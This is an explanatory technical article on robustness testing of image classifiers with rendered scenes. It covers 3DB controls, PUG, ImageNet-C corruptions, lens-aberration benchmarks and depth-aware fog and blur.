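# Testing image classifiers with controlled changes to pose, background and camera

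## Why classifiers are tested with controlled scenes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "coffee mug" or "school bus". Researchers usually judge a classifier by running it on a large collection of labelled photographs and counting how often it is right, but this count doesn't show which features of a scene make it fail. Controlled scene tests are used to find those features. The tester builds a three-dimensional scene in software and produces an image from it, then changes one property by a known amount, such as the angle of the object, the background or the zoom of the camera. The tester then produces a second image and compares the classifier's two answers.

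### Scores, labels and accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with (normally) three colour values. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, a study of familiar objects in odd positions, write the classifier as a function f that turns this grid into a probability distribution over 1,000 classes. The network first computes a raw score z for every class, and a step called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

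p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000))

The class with the largest p is the top-1 label, and its p is the classifier's confidence. A picture of a mug might get 0.62 for "coffee mug" and 0.20 for "cup", with the remaining 0.18 divided among the other 998 classes. The top-1 label can be wrong even when confidence is high. Alcorn and colleagues found wrong labels with a confidence of 0.7 or more across the whole range of positions they tried. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the top-1 label is correct.

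The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that has been the field's standard test since an annual competition began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered pictures from Flickr and other search engines and had people label them by hand, with one correct label per picture. The most widely used version has, by ImageNet's count, 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a classifier on pictures it did not learn from) and 100,000 for testing.

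*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that top-1 accuracy on those 50,000 validation images is still the number vision papers give most often. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all the images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Among the 48,114 images that do show one of the classes, the old label matches one of the new ones for 43,964, or 91.4%. A perfect classifier could therefore score at most about 91.4% against the old labels. EVA-02, the best model in the comparison, is already very close to that limit at 91.33%. It does make mistakes, so part of its score must come from reproducing errors in the labels.

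Multimodal language models, which are general-purpose systems that accept both text and images, are harder to test because they answer in words that the tester has to match to the class list. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the matching rule matters. On 625 of the ImageNet classes, a model named LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when it had to pick a name from the full list and any answer off the list counted as an error. The same model scored 62.0% when it answered freely and software looked up the nearest class name. A tester who compares two images therefore has to use the same matching rule for both, or a changed label may be due more to the matching than to the scene.

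### Two photographs of a mug

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a mug in a kitchen but mislabels one of a mug on a pier. The background is the most obvious difference, but the pier photograph was probably also taken from further away, in daylight instead of lamplight, and with the mug's handle hidden. It may well show a different mug, too. Any of these differences could have caused the error, and we can't tell which from the two photographs alone.

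Adding more photographs is of limited help because the differences between them tend to occur together. Mugs on piers, for example, are usually photographed in daylight. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) reports this problem in an existing set of car images, where some pairings of category and viewpoint are so much more common than others that controlled experiments are hard to run. *PUG* (2023), which introduces a family of rendered datasets, describes a similar problem with Nico++, a set of real photographs for studying how classifiers cope with new surroundings. Every photograph in it has its own background, so when a model fails, nobody can tell whether the background or the particular object caused the failure.

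A renderer is software that turns a description of a three-dimensional scene into an image. It lets a tester keep the mug, camera and angle the same and change only the background, from a kitchen to a pier. If the classifier's label then changes from right to wrong, the new background caused the error. *PUG* gives the example of an elephant that a model recognises on a road but not in a museum.

A background swap must change only what the tester thinks it changes. Many renderers take their surroundings from an environment map, a panoramic image that also lights the scene, so replacing the background changes the lighting too. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) used backgrounds of this kind with sixteen objects to test ResNet-18, a small network whose 69.8% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is well below that of current models. Its average accuracy on a background called "gray pier" was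 a fifth of its accuracy on "factory yard". This fivefold difference combines the effects of the backgrounds' appearance and their lighting.

### From a scene to pixels

A rendered object starts as a mesh, a list of triangles that approximate its surface. The corners of these triangles are called vertices. The thirty objects that Alcorn and colleagues used had 9,908 triangles on average. Flat images called textures wrap around the mesh and give it colour and pattern. The scene also needs lights, a camera and a background.

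*Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) divides the remaining work into two problems, finding what is visible in each pixel and what colour it appears to be. The survey *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) describes the usual steps. The renderer converts the vertices from the object's own coordinates into coordinates centred on the camera, then projects them onto the image plane. Where several triangles land on the same pixel, a depth buffer (a record of the nearest distance found so far at each pixel) determines which is in front. For every visible point, the renderer then looks up the texture and combines the material with the incoming light to get a colour. A final filter smooths the jagged edges. Ray tracing instead produces an image by following paths of light through the scene. The rendering system pbrt uses this method, and the *Introduction*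 to its textbook explains that such physically based techniques use the principles of physics to model the interaction of light and matter.

All of this fits into one line of notation, which Alcorn and colleagues use:

x = R(φ), with φ = {V, T, B, C, L}

Here x is the finished image, R is the renderer, and φ (phi) stands for the scene parameters, the numbers and files that specify the scene.

| Symbol | What it holds | A change that leaves a mug a mug |
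|---|---|---|
| V | vertices of the mesh | turn the mug by 30 degrees |
| T | texture images | replace white glaze with blue |
| B | background image | replace the kitchen with a pier |
| C | camera parameters | zoom out a little |
| L | lighting parameters | dim the lamp |

The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) divides the parameters differently, into shape, material, camera and lighting, with no separate entry for the background. The division matters mainly because a tester can hold a parameter fixed only if the description lists it separately.

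### Changes that keep the correct label

A controlled change is a map g that takes one set of scene parameters to another, φ to g(φ), and leaves the correct label as it was. If y(φ) is the correct label for the scene φ, the condition is

y(g(φ)) = y(φ)

The classifier then receives R(φ) and R(g(φ)) and should give both the same label. In the mug example, g replaces B and leaves V, T, C and L unchanged.

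The software does not ensure that a label still fits an image after the scene changes. Work on damaged photographs tends to assume that it does. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a corrupted image the same label as the clean one, which is reasonable for a little added noise. With scenes, the assumption depends on the size of the change. If the camera moves back far enough, a mug shrinks to a speck. Volkov and colleagues had this problem with real photographs. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but gave up because people could recognise objects a few dozen pixels in size only from context and after zooming in, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. A rendered mug of that size is still a mug in the scene file, but it is doubtful that the image still deserves the label "coffee mug", so an error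 there is weak evidence against the classifier.

The pier raises a different problem because "pier" is one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the second render may have two correct labels. Counting "pier" as a mistake would then overstate how much the background harms accuracy. The tester can choose surroundings that contain no ImageNet object, or accept any label that is true of the image, as Volkov and colleagues do when scoring.

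### Average case and worst case

One pair of renders shows that a change can flip an answer. How often it does so across a range of scenes, and whether it ever does, are separate matters, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. Write S for the range of scenes under test, D for a rule that draws scenes from it at random, and top(x) for the classifier's top-1 label:

average case: the probability that top(R(φ)) = y when D draws φ from S

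worst case: whether top(R(φ)) = y for every φ in S

If a tester renders a mug at 1,000 random angles and the classifier gets 990 right, its average-case accuracy is 99%. But it fails the worst-case test, because it misclassifies the mug at ten of those angles.

These are scene versions of two formulas for photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines the average-case measure as the expected accuracy over a family of corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. Adversarial robustness, the usual worst-case measure, is the accuracy under the most damaging small change to the pixels that an opponent could tailor to that classifier. The paper also defines a third quantity, the chance that the classifier gives the same answer before and after a small change, whether or not the answer is correct. This needs to be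 reported separately, because a classifier that calls the mug a bucket in every scene would have perfect consistency despite always being wrong.

A single render is enough to prove a worst-case failure, but no finite number of renders can rule one out over a continuous range of angles. Average accuracy is easier to estimate. With 1,000 independent renders and an accuracy of 99%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. But the average depends on the rule D as well as the classifier. A rule that draws every orientation with equal probability produces as many upside-down mugs as upright ones, unlike a real kitchen. Hendrycks and Dietterich want the probabilities in their formula to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, and few scene tests can meet that standard. A low average over all orientations is therefore a poor guide to how often the classifier would fail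 in a real kitchen, but averages are a fair basis for comparing two classifiers on the same renders.

### From turntables to game engines

Researchers were varying one thing at a time before they used renderers to do it. LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, used two cameras to photograph fifty toys, all painted in uniform colours, from 36 directions around the object and 9 heights under 6 lighting conditions, producing 194,400 images. Huang and LeCun (2005) released a smaller edition, described in *The small NORB Dataset, V1.0*, with 24,300 image pairs for training and as many for testing. It includes a file that gives a brief scene description for each pair, recording the toy, height, direction and lighting.

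Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015), in *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?*, took turntable photography close to its practical limit. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the type of classifier that dominated the field at the time.) They objected that web collections contain many different cars but show each from one arbitrary viewpoint, and that older turntable datasets were too small to train large networks. Their rig used eleven cameras on an arch, eight table rotations, five lighting conditions and three focus settings, which gave 1,320 images for every pairing of toy and background. *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information* (2016) calls the resulting dataset iLab-20M, and it holds about 22 million images. The objects were still toy vehicles on printed satellite pictures, and each new background required another round of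 photography.

Rendering avoided that problem. In the same year, *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?* (2015) used simple computer graphics to vary colour, texture, background, pose and shape, and concluded that the network had learned to disregard the colour and texture of objects. A later result from Leclerc and colleagues seems to conflict with this. When they wrapped everyday objects in animal skins, ResNet-18's accuracy on images it had previously classified correctly fell by 90 to 95%. The two findings may be compatible, since a network can recognise an object without its texture and still be misled by the wrong texture.

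By the late 2010s, several groups had connected renderers directly to classifiers. Much of this work searched for worst cases using differentiable renderers, which also compute how the image would respond to a small change in each scene parameter. A search can use this information to move step by step towards an error. Alcorn and colleagues searched over an object's position and rotation in this way, and also sampled them at random. The 2020 study of viewpoints introduced Biased-Cars, a controlled dataset for testing combinations of car model and viewing angle missing from a network's training data.

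Each of these studies needed its own tools. The 3DB framework, which researchers at MIT and Microsoft released in 2021, put the common changes into one program and let users combine them. Leclerc and colleagues describe its approach as a more average-case notion of robustness. The team's practical motive, given on Microsoft's *3DB* page, is that the stakes are often too high to deploy a vision system and collect its failures as they happen.

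Renders allowed full control over a scene, which photographs rarely do, but they often looked artificial. In 2023, *PUG*, from researchers at Meta, Mila and the Université de Montréal, made them more realistic by using the Unreal Engine, software built for video games, with scenery and objects from the engine's marketplace. Its animal set contains 215,040 images, one for every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations. Rendering them all took about an hour on 64 graphics processors.

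## How a control is defined and applied to a scene

To test a classifier on thousands of scenes, software has to make the same kind of change every time and record how large it was, so it needs an exact definition of the change. Leclerc and colleagues call this definition a control. It consists of a named transformation, such as a rotation, with declared parameters (three angles, for instance) and a range of permitted values for each. Their framework, 3DB, is a useful example because its code and documentation are public and all its controls follow the same pattern.

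### The five steps of a test

Leclerc and colleagues divide a test into five steps:

1. Setup: the user collects meshes of objects that the classifier should recognise, and environments to place them in.
2. Search space: the user chooses the controls and the range of each parameter.
3. Policy-guided search: a search policy, which is a rule for picking combinations of control values, determines the scenes that 3DB renders.
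4. Model loading: the user supplies the classifier.
5. Analysis: a dashboard displays the results.

3DB comes with a starter package of 3D models, environments and replacement textures, so a first test doesn't require any modelling. The second step depends most on the user's judgement, since the user should include only changes that they expect a classifier to withstand.

In the dashboard, the user picks two parameters as the axes of a heat map. For each remaining parameter, the user either selects one value with a slider or combines the results for all its values.

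### The path of one job

3DB splits the work between a server and one or more clients. The server reads the configuration file for the test, loads the 3D models, environments and search space, and sends jobs to the clients. Each job specifies the 3D model and environment that a client should load.

The client's renderer, by default the open-source program Blender, applies the controls and produces a colour image. On request it also produces a depth map (the distance to whatever each pixel shows), a segmentation map (which pixels belong to which object) or a UV map (which point on the object's surface each pixel shows). An inference module passes the colour image to the classifier and collects the prediction. An evaluator then computes the chosen measures, such as whether the top-1 label is correct. The client returns all of this to the server, which holds it in a buffer while a separate process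 writes it to disk.

3DB's *Writing a configuration file* lists the outputs of each render: the image, the prediction, the values of the control parameters, and identifiers for the object and image. The log must record the parameter values because plotting accuracy against angle, for example, requires the angle for every prediction. With a complete log, the analysis can be very simple. A sample 3DB script groups the entries by environment and prints the accuracy and the most frequent prediction for each.

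Rendering takes up most of the time. Leclerc and colleagues report about 15 seconds per image for a complex environment, but an overall rate of around 100 images per second. This implies that their machines were working on some 1,500 images at once. With dummy clients that skipped the rendering, the system handled an average of 415 jobs per second.

### What a control declares

Every control in 3DB is a small piece of Python code that declares its parameters and changes the image according to their values, as *threedb.controls.base_control* specifies. A continuous parameter can take any value between a minimum and a maximum, while a discrete parameter has a list of allowed values. For example, the control that adds noise, blur and similar damage to a finished image has a discrete severity of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

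The user can replace a default range. If the user names a parameter that the control doesn't declare, 3DB raises an error, so a misspelt "rotaton_x" stops the test instead of leaving the mug unturned in every image. A second safeguard, the function check_arguments, compares the values for a render with the control's declarations and returns either true or an error message. In the sample controls in 3DB's tutorial *Adding Custom Controls*, a failed check halts the program before anything in the scene changes.

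### Apply and unapply

The function that makes the change is called apply, and it comes in two forms. A rendered control, which 3DB's documentation also calls a pre-processing control, changes the scene before the renderer makes the image. A post-processing control changes the pixels afterwards. The two forms take different inputs and return different outputs:

| Kind of control | Function | Takes | Returns |
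|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | apply | the scene and the parameter values | nothing, because it edits the scene in place |
| Rendered | unapply | the scene | nothing, because it restores the scene in place |
| Post-processing | apply | an image and the parameter values | a changed image |

Here θ (theta) stands for the control's parameter values, and R and φ are the renderer and the scene parameters, as before. A rendered control g changes the scene parameters before rendering, so the classifier receives the image R(g_θ(φ)). A post-processing control h changes the image after rendering, so the classifier receives h_θ(R(φ)). Because h leaves φ unchanged, the scene does not need to be restored afterwards.

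Leclerc and colleagues describe a custom control as a function from a 3D state and a set of parameters to a new state. Read literally, this would leave the old state available for the next render. The code instead overwrites the scene in memory because, as 3DB explains, rebuilding a scene is usually very expensive. The next render would then start from the altered scene, and unapply exists to prevent this. If u stands for unapply, the requirement is

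u(g_θ(φ)) = φ for every permitted θ

As the table shows, unapply receives the scene but not the parameter values. If a control moved the mug by 0.5, unapply isn't given that number to subtract. According to the documentation, apply should therefore attach whatever the reversal needs, such as the original position, to the object itself.

### Turning the mug and moving it

The orientation control has three continuous parameters, rotation_x, rotation_y and rotation_z. Each runs by default from −π to π, according to 3DB's *threedb.controls.blender.orientation*. The angles are in radians, so π is half a turn and the range covers a full circle. (That page opens with a description of a different control, one that covers the object with another object, so its list of parameters is the safer guide.)

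After checking the values, the control selects Blender's "XYZ" rotation mode and writes the three angles into the object's rotation. The mode sets the order of the turns, which affects the final orientation. For example, suppose a mug stands upright when all three angles are zero, with its opening pointing up the z-axis. The values (π/2, 0, π/2) turn it a quarter turn about the x-axis and then a quarter turn about the z-axis, which leaves the opening pointing along the x-axis. In the opposite order, the same two turns would leave it pointing along the negative y-axis.

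The control sets the mug's rotation outright, so requesting 30 degrees twice leaves it at 30 degrees, not 60. The tutorial's version has no unapply function and does not need one as long as every render sets all three angles.

The position control works differently. Its parameters, offset_x, offset_y and offset_z, move the object along the axes of the scene, and 3DB gives each a default range of −1 to 1. The offsets are relative to the object's original position, so the control adds them to the coordinates that it finds. If unapply were missing, the second render would start from where the first one left the mug. Here is what would happen to a mug that starts at x = 0:

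| Render | Requested offset | Position with unapply | Position without unapply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The log would record an offset of 0.3 for the fourth image, when the mug was at 1.0. The discrepancy tends to grow. If a policy draws each offset uniformly from −1 to 1, a single draw has a variance of 1/3, and the standard deviation of the position after n renders is √(n/3). After 300 renders that is 10 units, ten times the largest offset the control permits. The discrepancy grows faster with a fixed offset. One of 3DB's sample files fixes offset_y at 0.5, which would move the object 50 units in 100 renders.

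Such a fault could be hard to notice in the images. 3DB's camera control points the camera at the object, so the mug might stay in view while it drifted across the scene. A tester can check for drift by comparing the object's coordinates before apply and after unapply, which should match.

### Writing the test down

A user describes a 3DB test in a configuration file, which has sections for the classifier, the evaluator, the renderer, the controls, the search policy and the logs. The file format is YAML, a way of writing settings as plain text. The controls section of a small test could look like this:

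```yaml
controls:
  - module: "threedb.controls.blender.position"
    offset_x: [-0.3, 0.3]
    offset_y: 0.0
    offset_z: 0.0
  - module: "threedb.controls.blender.orientation"
    rotation_z: [-1.57, 1.57]
    rotation_x: -1.57
    rotation_y: 0.0
```

A parameter set to a single number keeps that value in every render, while a pair of numbers in square brackets gives a range from which the search policy chooses values. This test moves the object up to 0.3 units either way along one axis and rotates it up to a quarter turn either way about another, with the other four parameters fixed. If the policy is a grid with five values for each varying parameter, there are 25 combinations of offset and angle for each pairing of object and environment.

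If a 3DB file names a control but leaves out a parameter, that parameter still varies over its default range. The sample file for background tests, for example, names the orientation control without giving any angles, so the resulting images show a cup in random orientations. To vary only the background, a user must fix all three angles or remove the orientation control.

The sample files also share a base file, which holds the settings for the classifier, evaluator and logs. Each experiment's file refers to it and adds its own controls. This makes it easier to keep everything else equal when comparing two experiments, and another researcher can see what changed from a few lines.

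### Setting a scene that is already running

*PUG* does the same task through a different interface. Its developers import objects and backgrounds into the Unreal Engine's editor, build an adjustable scene from them and compile it into a program. The program keeps the scene running and accepts instructions over WebRTC, a technology for live communication between programs. The tester writes the desired values in a JSON file, another plain-text format for settings, and a Python library called TorchMultiverse sends them to the scene. Once the scene has updated, the tester sends a command that freezes it and returns an image. At 512 by 512 pixels, this takes about a second on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

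Each control's value describes a state of the scene, not a change to it. For an image of an elephant in a museum, the values would include "Museum" for the world, "Elephant" for the character, 1.0 for the character's scale and 45 for the camera's horizontal angle. Each dataset comes with a spreadsheet file that lists all the values used for each image, with one row per image.

This avoids the drift problem as long as each request gives a value for every factor, because each new value replaces the old one instead of adding to it. Before compiling the scene, however, the developers must decide which properties will be adjustable. In 3DB, a user can add a control later by writing a short Python file, which can use anything in Blender's programming interface. The tutorial suggests finding the right instruction by making the change by hand in Blender, which then displays the matching line of Python.

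### Filling the mug

Leclerc and colleagues used this freedom to investigate why ResNet-18 was less accurate on a mug when its inside was visible. They had found this by combining UV maps with the classifier's answers to see how accuracy depended on which part of an object was visible. They suspected that context was responsible, because coffee mugs in ImageNet's photographs usually contain coffee. A network trained on those photographs may have learned to look for the coffee as well as the mug, and an empty mug seen from above would lack that cue.

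If this hypothesis is right, changing only the liquid while keeping the same camera and mug should change the classifier's answer, and coffee should favour the label "coffee mug". To test this, the researchers wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The control, 3DB's *threedb.controls.blender.mug_liquid*, has two continuous parameters, ratio_milk and ratio_coffee, each from 0 to 1, with water making up the rest. They then rendered the mixtures on a grid of viewpoints from which the inside of the mug was visible.

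Leclerc and colleagues found that, as predicted, at least one change of liquid altered ResNet-18's label in 79.3% of viewpoints. The model was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water moved its predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk moved them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One of the researchers went from the hypothesis to these results in less than a day.

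The experiment shows that the liquid affects the classifier's answer, since nothing else in the scene changed. It is weaker evidence of why the liquid matters. Coffee is also much darker than milk, and a dark disc may make the rim of the mug stand out. A blue liquid as dark as coffee would help to separate the two explanations. If it worked as well as coffee, contrast would be the more likely cause.

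The 20.7% figure measures consistency, not accuracy, and it depends on the number of mixtures, because each additional liquid is another chance for the label to change. Some of the changes were probably minor, since "cup" is a reasonable name for a mug of milk. ResNet-18 was also poor at recognising the rendered mug. Even in an easy pose on a white background, it was right only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% on ImageNet's photographs of coffee mugs. A network with low confidence in its label tends to change it more readily, so the result may not hold for stronger classifiers.

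### What a usable definition needs

The units of a control are easy to get wrong. In the tutorial, the user types rotations of 180, 90 and 45 degrees into Blender's panel, but the orientation control takes radians, and a rotation of 90 radians is fourteen full turns plus 117 degrees. The position control measures distance in the scene's own units, so an offset of 0.5 could be a small shift in one scene and several mug-widths in another. 3DB's *threedb.controls.blender.obj_loc_in_frame* describes a control that avoids this problem by measuring position within the picture, from −1 at the left or bottom edge to 1 at the right or top.

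The range should contain only scenes that make sense. The liquid control lets each ratio go up to 1 separately, so its ranges include 0.8 milk with 0.7 coffee, which would require −0.5 water. With five evenly spaced values per ratio, 10 of the 25 combinations are impossible. Separate limits on each parameter can't enforce the rule that the two ratios must add up to no more than 1, so the tester has to exclude these cases in the search.

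A neutral value gives the tester something to compare with. Ideally it is a setting θ₀ that leaves the scene as it was:

g_θ₀(φ) = φ

An offset of zero can serve as a control's neutral setting, but zero is not always the natural choice. Two of 3DB's sample files fix rotation_x at −1.57, a quarter turn, presumably to stand their objects upright. For zoom, 3DB uses 1 for a view that shows the whole object with a small margin. The liquid control has no setting for an empty mug, because setting milk and coffee to zero gives a mug full of water. The experiment could therefore compare one liquid with another, but not a full mug with an empty one, although the hypothesis began with the visible inside of the mug.

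The label must also stay correct across the whole range. When the position within the picture reaches 1, the centre of the mug lies on the edge and roughly half of it is outside the image. If both coordinates are 1, the mug sits in a corner and only about a quarter of it is visible. Other objects can also block the view. *PUG* did not filter its images for this and warns that the object may be blocked in some of them. A tester can use the segmentation map to count the object's visible pixels and discard images with too few.

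Finally, a control should leave every other property unchanged, or at least record what else it changes. 3DB's camera control first places the camera at the requested viewpoint and then moves it nearer or further to meet the requested zoom, so its final position usually differs from the one in the configuration file. A dataset's design can also change two properties together. PUG: ImageNet, a set of 88,328 rendered images for testing ImageNet classifiers, normally changes one factor at a time against a plain salt flat, but its lighting tests place the objects in an opera house. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, averaged 13.6% accuracy across the light settings and 35.7% across the object sizes, but the gap reflects the new background as well as the light. The light settings include plain white, so comparing white with coloured light inside the opera house would isolate the effect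 of colour.

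## Changes made before rendering and changes made to the finished image

A tester can add many effects, such as fog, either to the scene before rendering (a rendered control) or to the pixels of the finished image (a post-processing control). The two images may look alike, but the post-processing control has far less information about the scene to work from, which affects how to interpret a classifier's wrong answer.

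### What the finished image leaves out

A rendered control changes a description of the scene that includes the distance to every surface, the sides of objects that face away from the camera, and the lights. If the control moves the mug, the renderer also moves the mug's shadow and shows the part of the table that the mug had hidden. A post-processing control receives only the pixels of the finished image. Even if 3DB also renders a depth map, it doesn't pass the map to the control.

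*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) adds camera shake to single images. It uses the distance to each pixel to turn an image into a cloud of points in space, then moves a virtual camera through the cloud and combines the views. As the camera moves, gaps open where foreground objects hid the background. A separate program has to fill these gaps with plausible guesses, whereas a renderer with the full scene would draw the real surfaces.

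The finished image also loses the full brightness of very bright objects. 3DB's corruption control converts the image to whole numbers from 0 to 255 before changing it, so a lamp twenty times as bright as the maximum is stored as white. If a shaking camera spreads the lamp's light over ten pixels, each one still gets twice the maximum, and the lamp leaves a white streak. Blurring the finished image over the same ten pixels can spread only the stored white, so the streak has a tenth of that brightness, and no blur setting can recover the lost light.

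### Turning the picture and turning the object

The simplest rotation turns the finished picture about its centre. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, combined this with a small shift. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u′ = u cos α − v sin α + δu

v′ = u sin α + v cos α + δv

where α is the angle and δu and δv are the shifts in pixels. Most of the new positions fall between pixels, so the software blends neighbouring colours.

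Engstrom and colleagues rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 30 degrees either way and tested a ResNet-50 that was right on 76.0% of the unrotated pictures. With one random angle per picture, its accuracy was 67.9%. When they tried 31 evenly spaced angles and counted a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every angle, accuracy fell to 45.0%. The angles that caused errors were often scattered across the range, with correct answers in between, so a test at a few angles can easily miss them.

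Part of this drop might come from the method, because turning a square picture by 30 degrees pushes about 15% of it out of the frame and leaves black corners of the same total area. To check whether the lost content mattered, Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on pictures with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. Its worst-case accuracy was even lower, at 23.8%, so lost content can't be the main cause. The black filling is harder to rule out, because networks trained with it did much worse when the test used mirrored edges instead, and vice versa.

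Rolling the camera about its line of sight turns the picture just as rotating the finished image would, but fills the corners with more of the scene. Kar and colleagues render this rotation in Blender from a 3D model of the surroundings.

Rearranging the pixels in a picture cannot turn the mug about its vertical axis. If the handle is behind the mug, the picture contains no handle pixels to move. For a plain cylinder seen from far away, a turn of 30 degrees replaces a sixth of the visible surface with surface that was hidden, and a half turn replaces all of it. Training on rotated pictures doesn't supply the hidden surface. Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy over picture rotations from 45.0% to 61.1% by training on the most damaging of ten random changes to each picture, but the training pictures still showed only the sides that the photographers had captured.

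### The ImageNet-C corruptions

The best-known collection of post-processing changes is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made from the ImageNet validation photographs. It has fifteen types of corruption:

| Category | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

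Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of each of the 50,000 photographs, or 3.75 million images. There are also four extra types for further experiments (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), and 3DB's corruption control offers all nineteen types.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each type, they add up the classifier's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

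CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The average over the fifteen types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. In 2019, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%. On clean photographs it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so its improvement over AlexNet was much larger on clean photographs than on damaged ones.

### Blur that depends on distance

ImageNet-C imitates an out-of-focus camera by replacing every pixel with a small disc of its colour and adding the discs together. The disc, called the blur kernel, is the same size everywhere in the picture. A real lens produces discs whose size depends on distance. For a simple thin lens, the diameter of the disc on the sensor, known as the circle of confusion, is

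b = a · F / (p − F) · |d − p| / d

where a is the diameter of the lens opening, F the focal length, p the distance at which the lens is focused, and d the distance to the point in question.

Take a 50 mm lens with a 25 mm opening, focused on a mug 1 metre away. For a wall at 3 metres, the formula gives

b = 25 × 50/950 × 2000/3000 ≈ 0.88 mm

On a sensor 36 mm wide, with the picture reduced to 224 pixels across, this is about 5.5 pixels. A point 10 cm behind the focus distance blurs into a disc of only 0.7 pixels, so nearly all of the mug stays sharp. Applying a uniform 5.5-pixel kernel to the whole image would blur the mug as much as the wall. An error on the uniformly blurred image could be due to the mug's lost detail, while an error on the image with realistic blur would more likely involve the background.

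3D Common Corruptions, the set of twenty changes that Kar and colleagues built, includes blur that varies with depth. Their software splits the scene into layers by depth, keeps a near or far region sharp, blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, and recombines the layers.

To check the result, they compared 200 of these images with versions made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for visual effects. They ran both sets through a network that estimates which way surfaces face, and its errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80. Uniform defocus blur gave a weaker match. This is good evidence that their method imitates After Effects, but the test didn't involve classifying objects, and neither set of blurred images came from a real lens.

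### Lens aberrations

Even in perfect focus, a real lens doesn't bring all the light from a point back to a single point. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, objected that a grey, symmetrical disc is a poor model of the result. Coma gives each point a lopsided smear, astigmatism stretches it in one direction, and colours can separate into fringes. Their benchmark, OpticsBench, starts from the shape of the light wave as it leaves the lens, which they write as a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials:

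W = λ · (A₁Z₁ + A₂Z₂ + …)

Here λ is the wavelength, and each coefficient A sets the amount of one aberration. A Fourier transform turns the wave into a separate blur kernel for each colour channel. Müller and colleagues chose four kinds of aberration (astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus with spherical aberration) at five severities, and matched the size of their kernels to ImageNet-C's discs.

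Because the blurs are roughly equal in size, differences between the two benchmarks should mostly reflect the blur's shape and colour. The follow-up, *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), reports that thirteen networks averaged 76.6% on clean ImageNet pictures and 42.7% on OpticsBench. The networks' ranking also changed with the type of blur. The ranking on disc blur had a correlation of 0.34 with the ranking on astigmatism and 0.06 with the ranking on coma, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These figures come from the fourth severity and leave out networks trained specially for robustness. A classifier's rank on ImageNet-C's defocus blur is therefore a poor guide to how well it classifies images from a bad lens.

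The size of the drop needs more caution because matching the disc kernels made the blur stronger than most cameras would produce across a whole picture, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. The 2025 work adds a second benchmark, LensCorruptions, with kernels from the published designs of 100 real lenses. To choose these lenses, the researchers traced light through 718 designs to find the blur at five distances from the centre of the picture. They sorted the lenses by implied sharpness and picked 100 at even intervals. With five distances for each lens, this gave 500 test sets.

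Both benchmarks apply one kernel to the whole image and ignore depth. Müller and colleagues justify this by citing the hyperfocal distance, beyond which everything is about equally sharp. For car cameras this distance is several metres, so the simplification suits distant objects, such as a pedestrian down the road, but not close ones, such as a mug on a desk.

### Fog over the picture and fog in the scene

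ImageNet-C's fog comes from an algorithm that draws a random cloud pattern, different for each photograph. The pattern is thicker in some places than others, but its thickness has nothing to do with how far away things are. Kar and colleagues use the standard optical model instead:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the colour of a pixel without fog, A is the colour of the fog's own light, d is the distance to the surface, and β sets how thick the fog is. The quantity t is the share of light from the surface that reaches the camera.

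With β at 0.1 per metre, a mug 2 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and the end of a pier 30 metres away keeps 5%. A uniform overlay with the average of these values would leave both at 43%, making the mug too faint and the pier far too visible. Thick fog could even make a nearby object easier to classify by hiding a cluttered background. A uniform overlay can't reproduce this effect, so a tester who used one would probably conclude that fog harms the classifier's performance more than it does.

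### Adding depth to ordinary photographs

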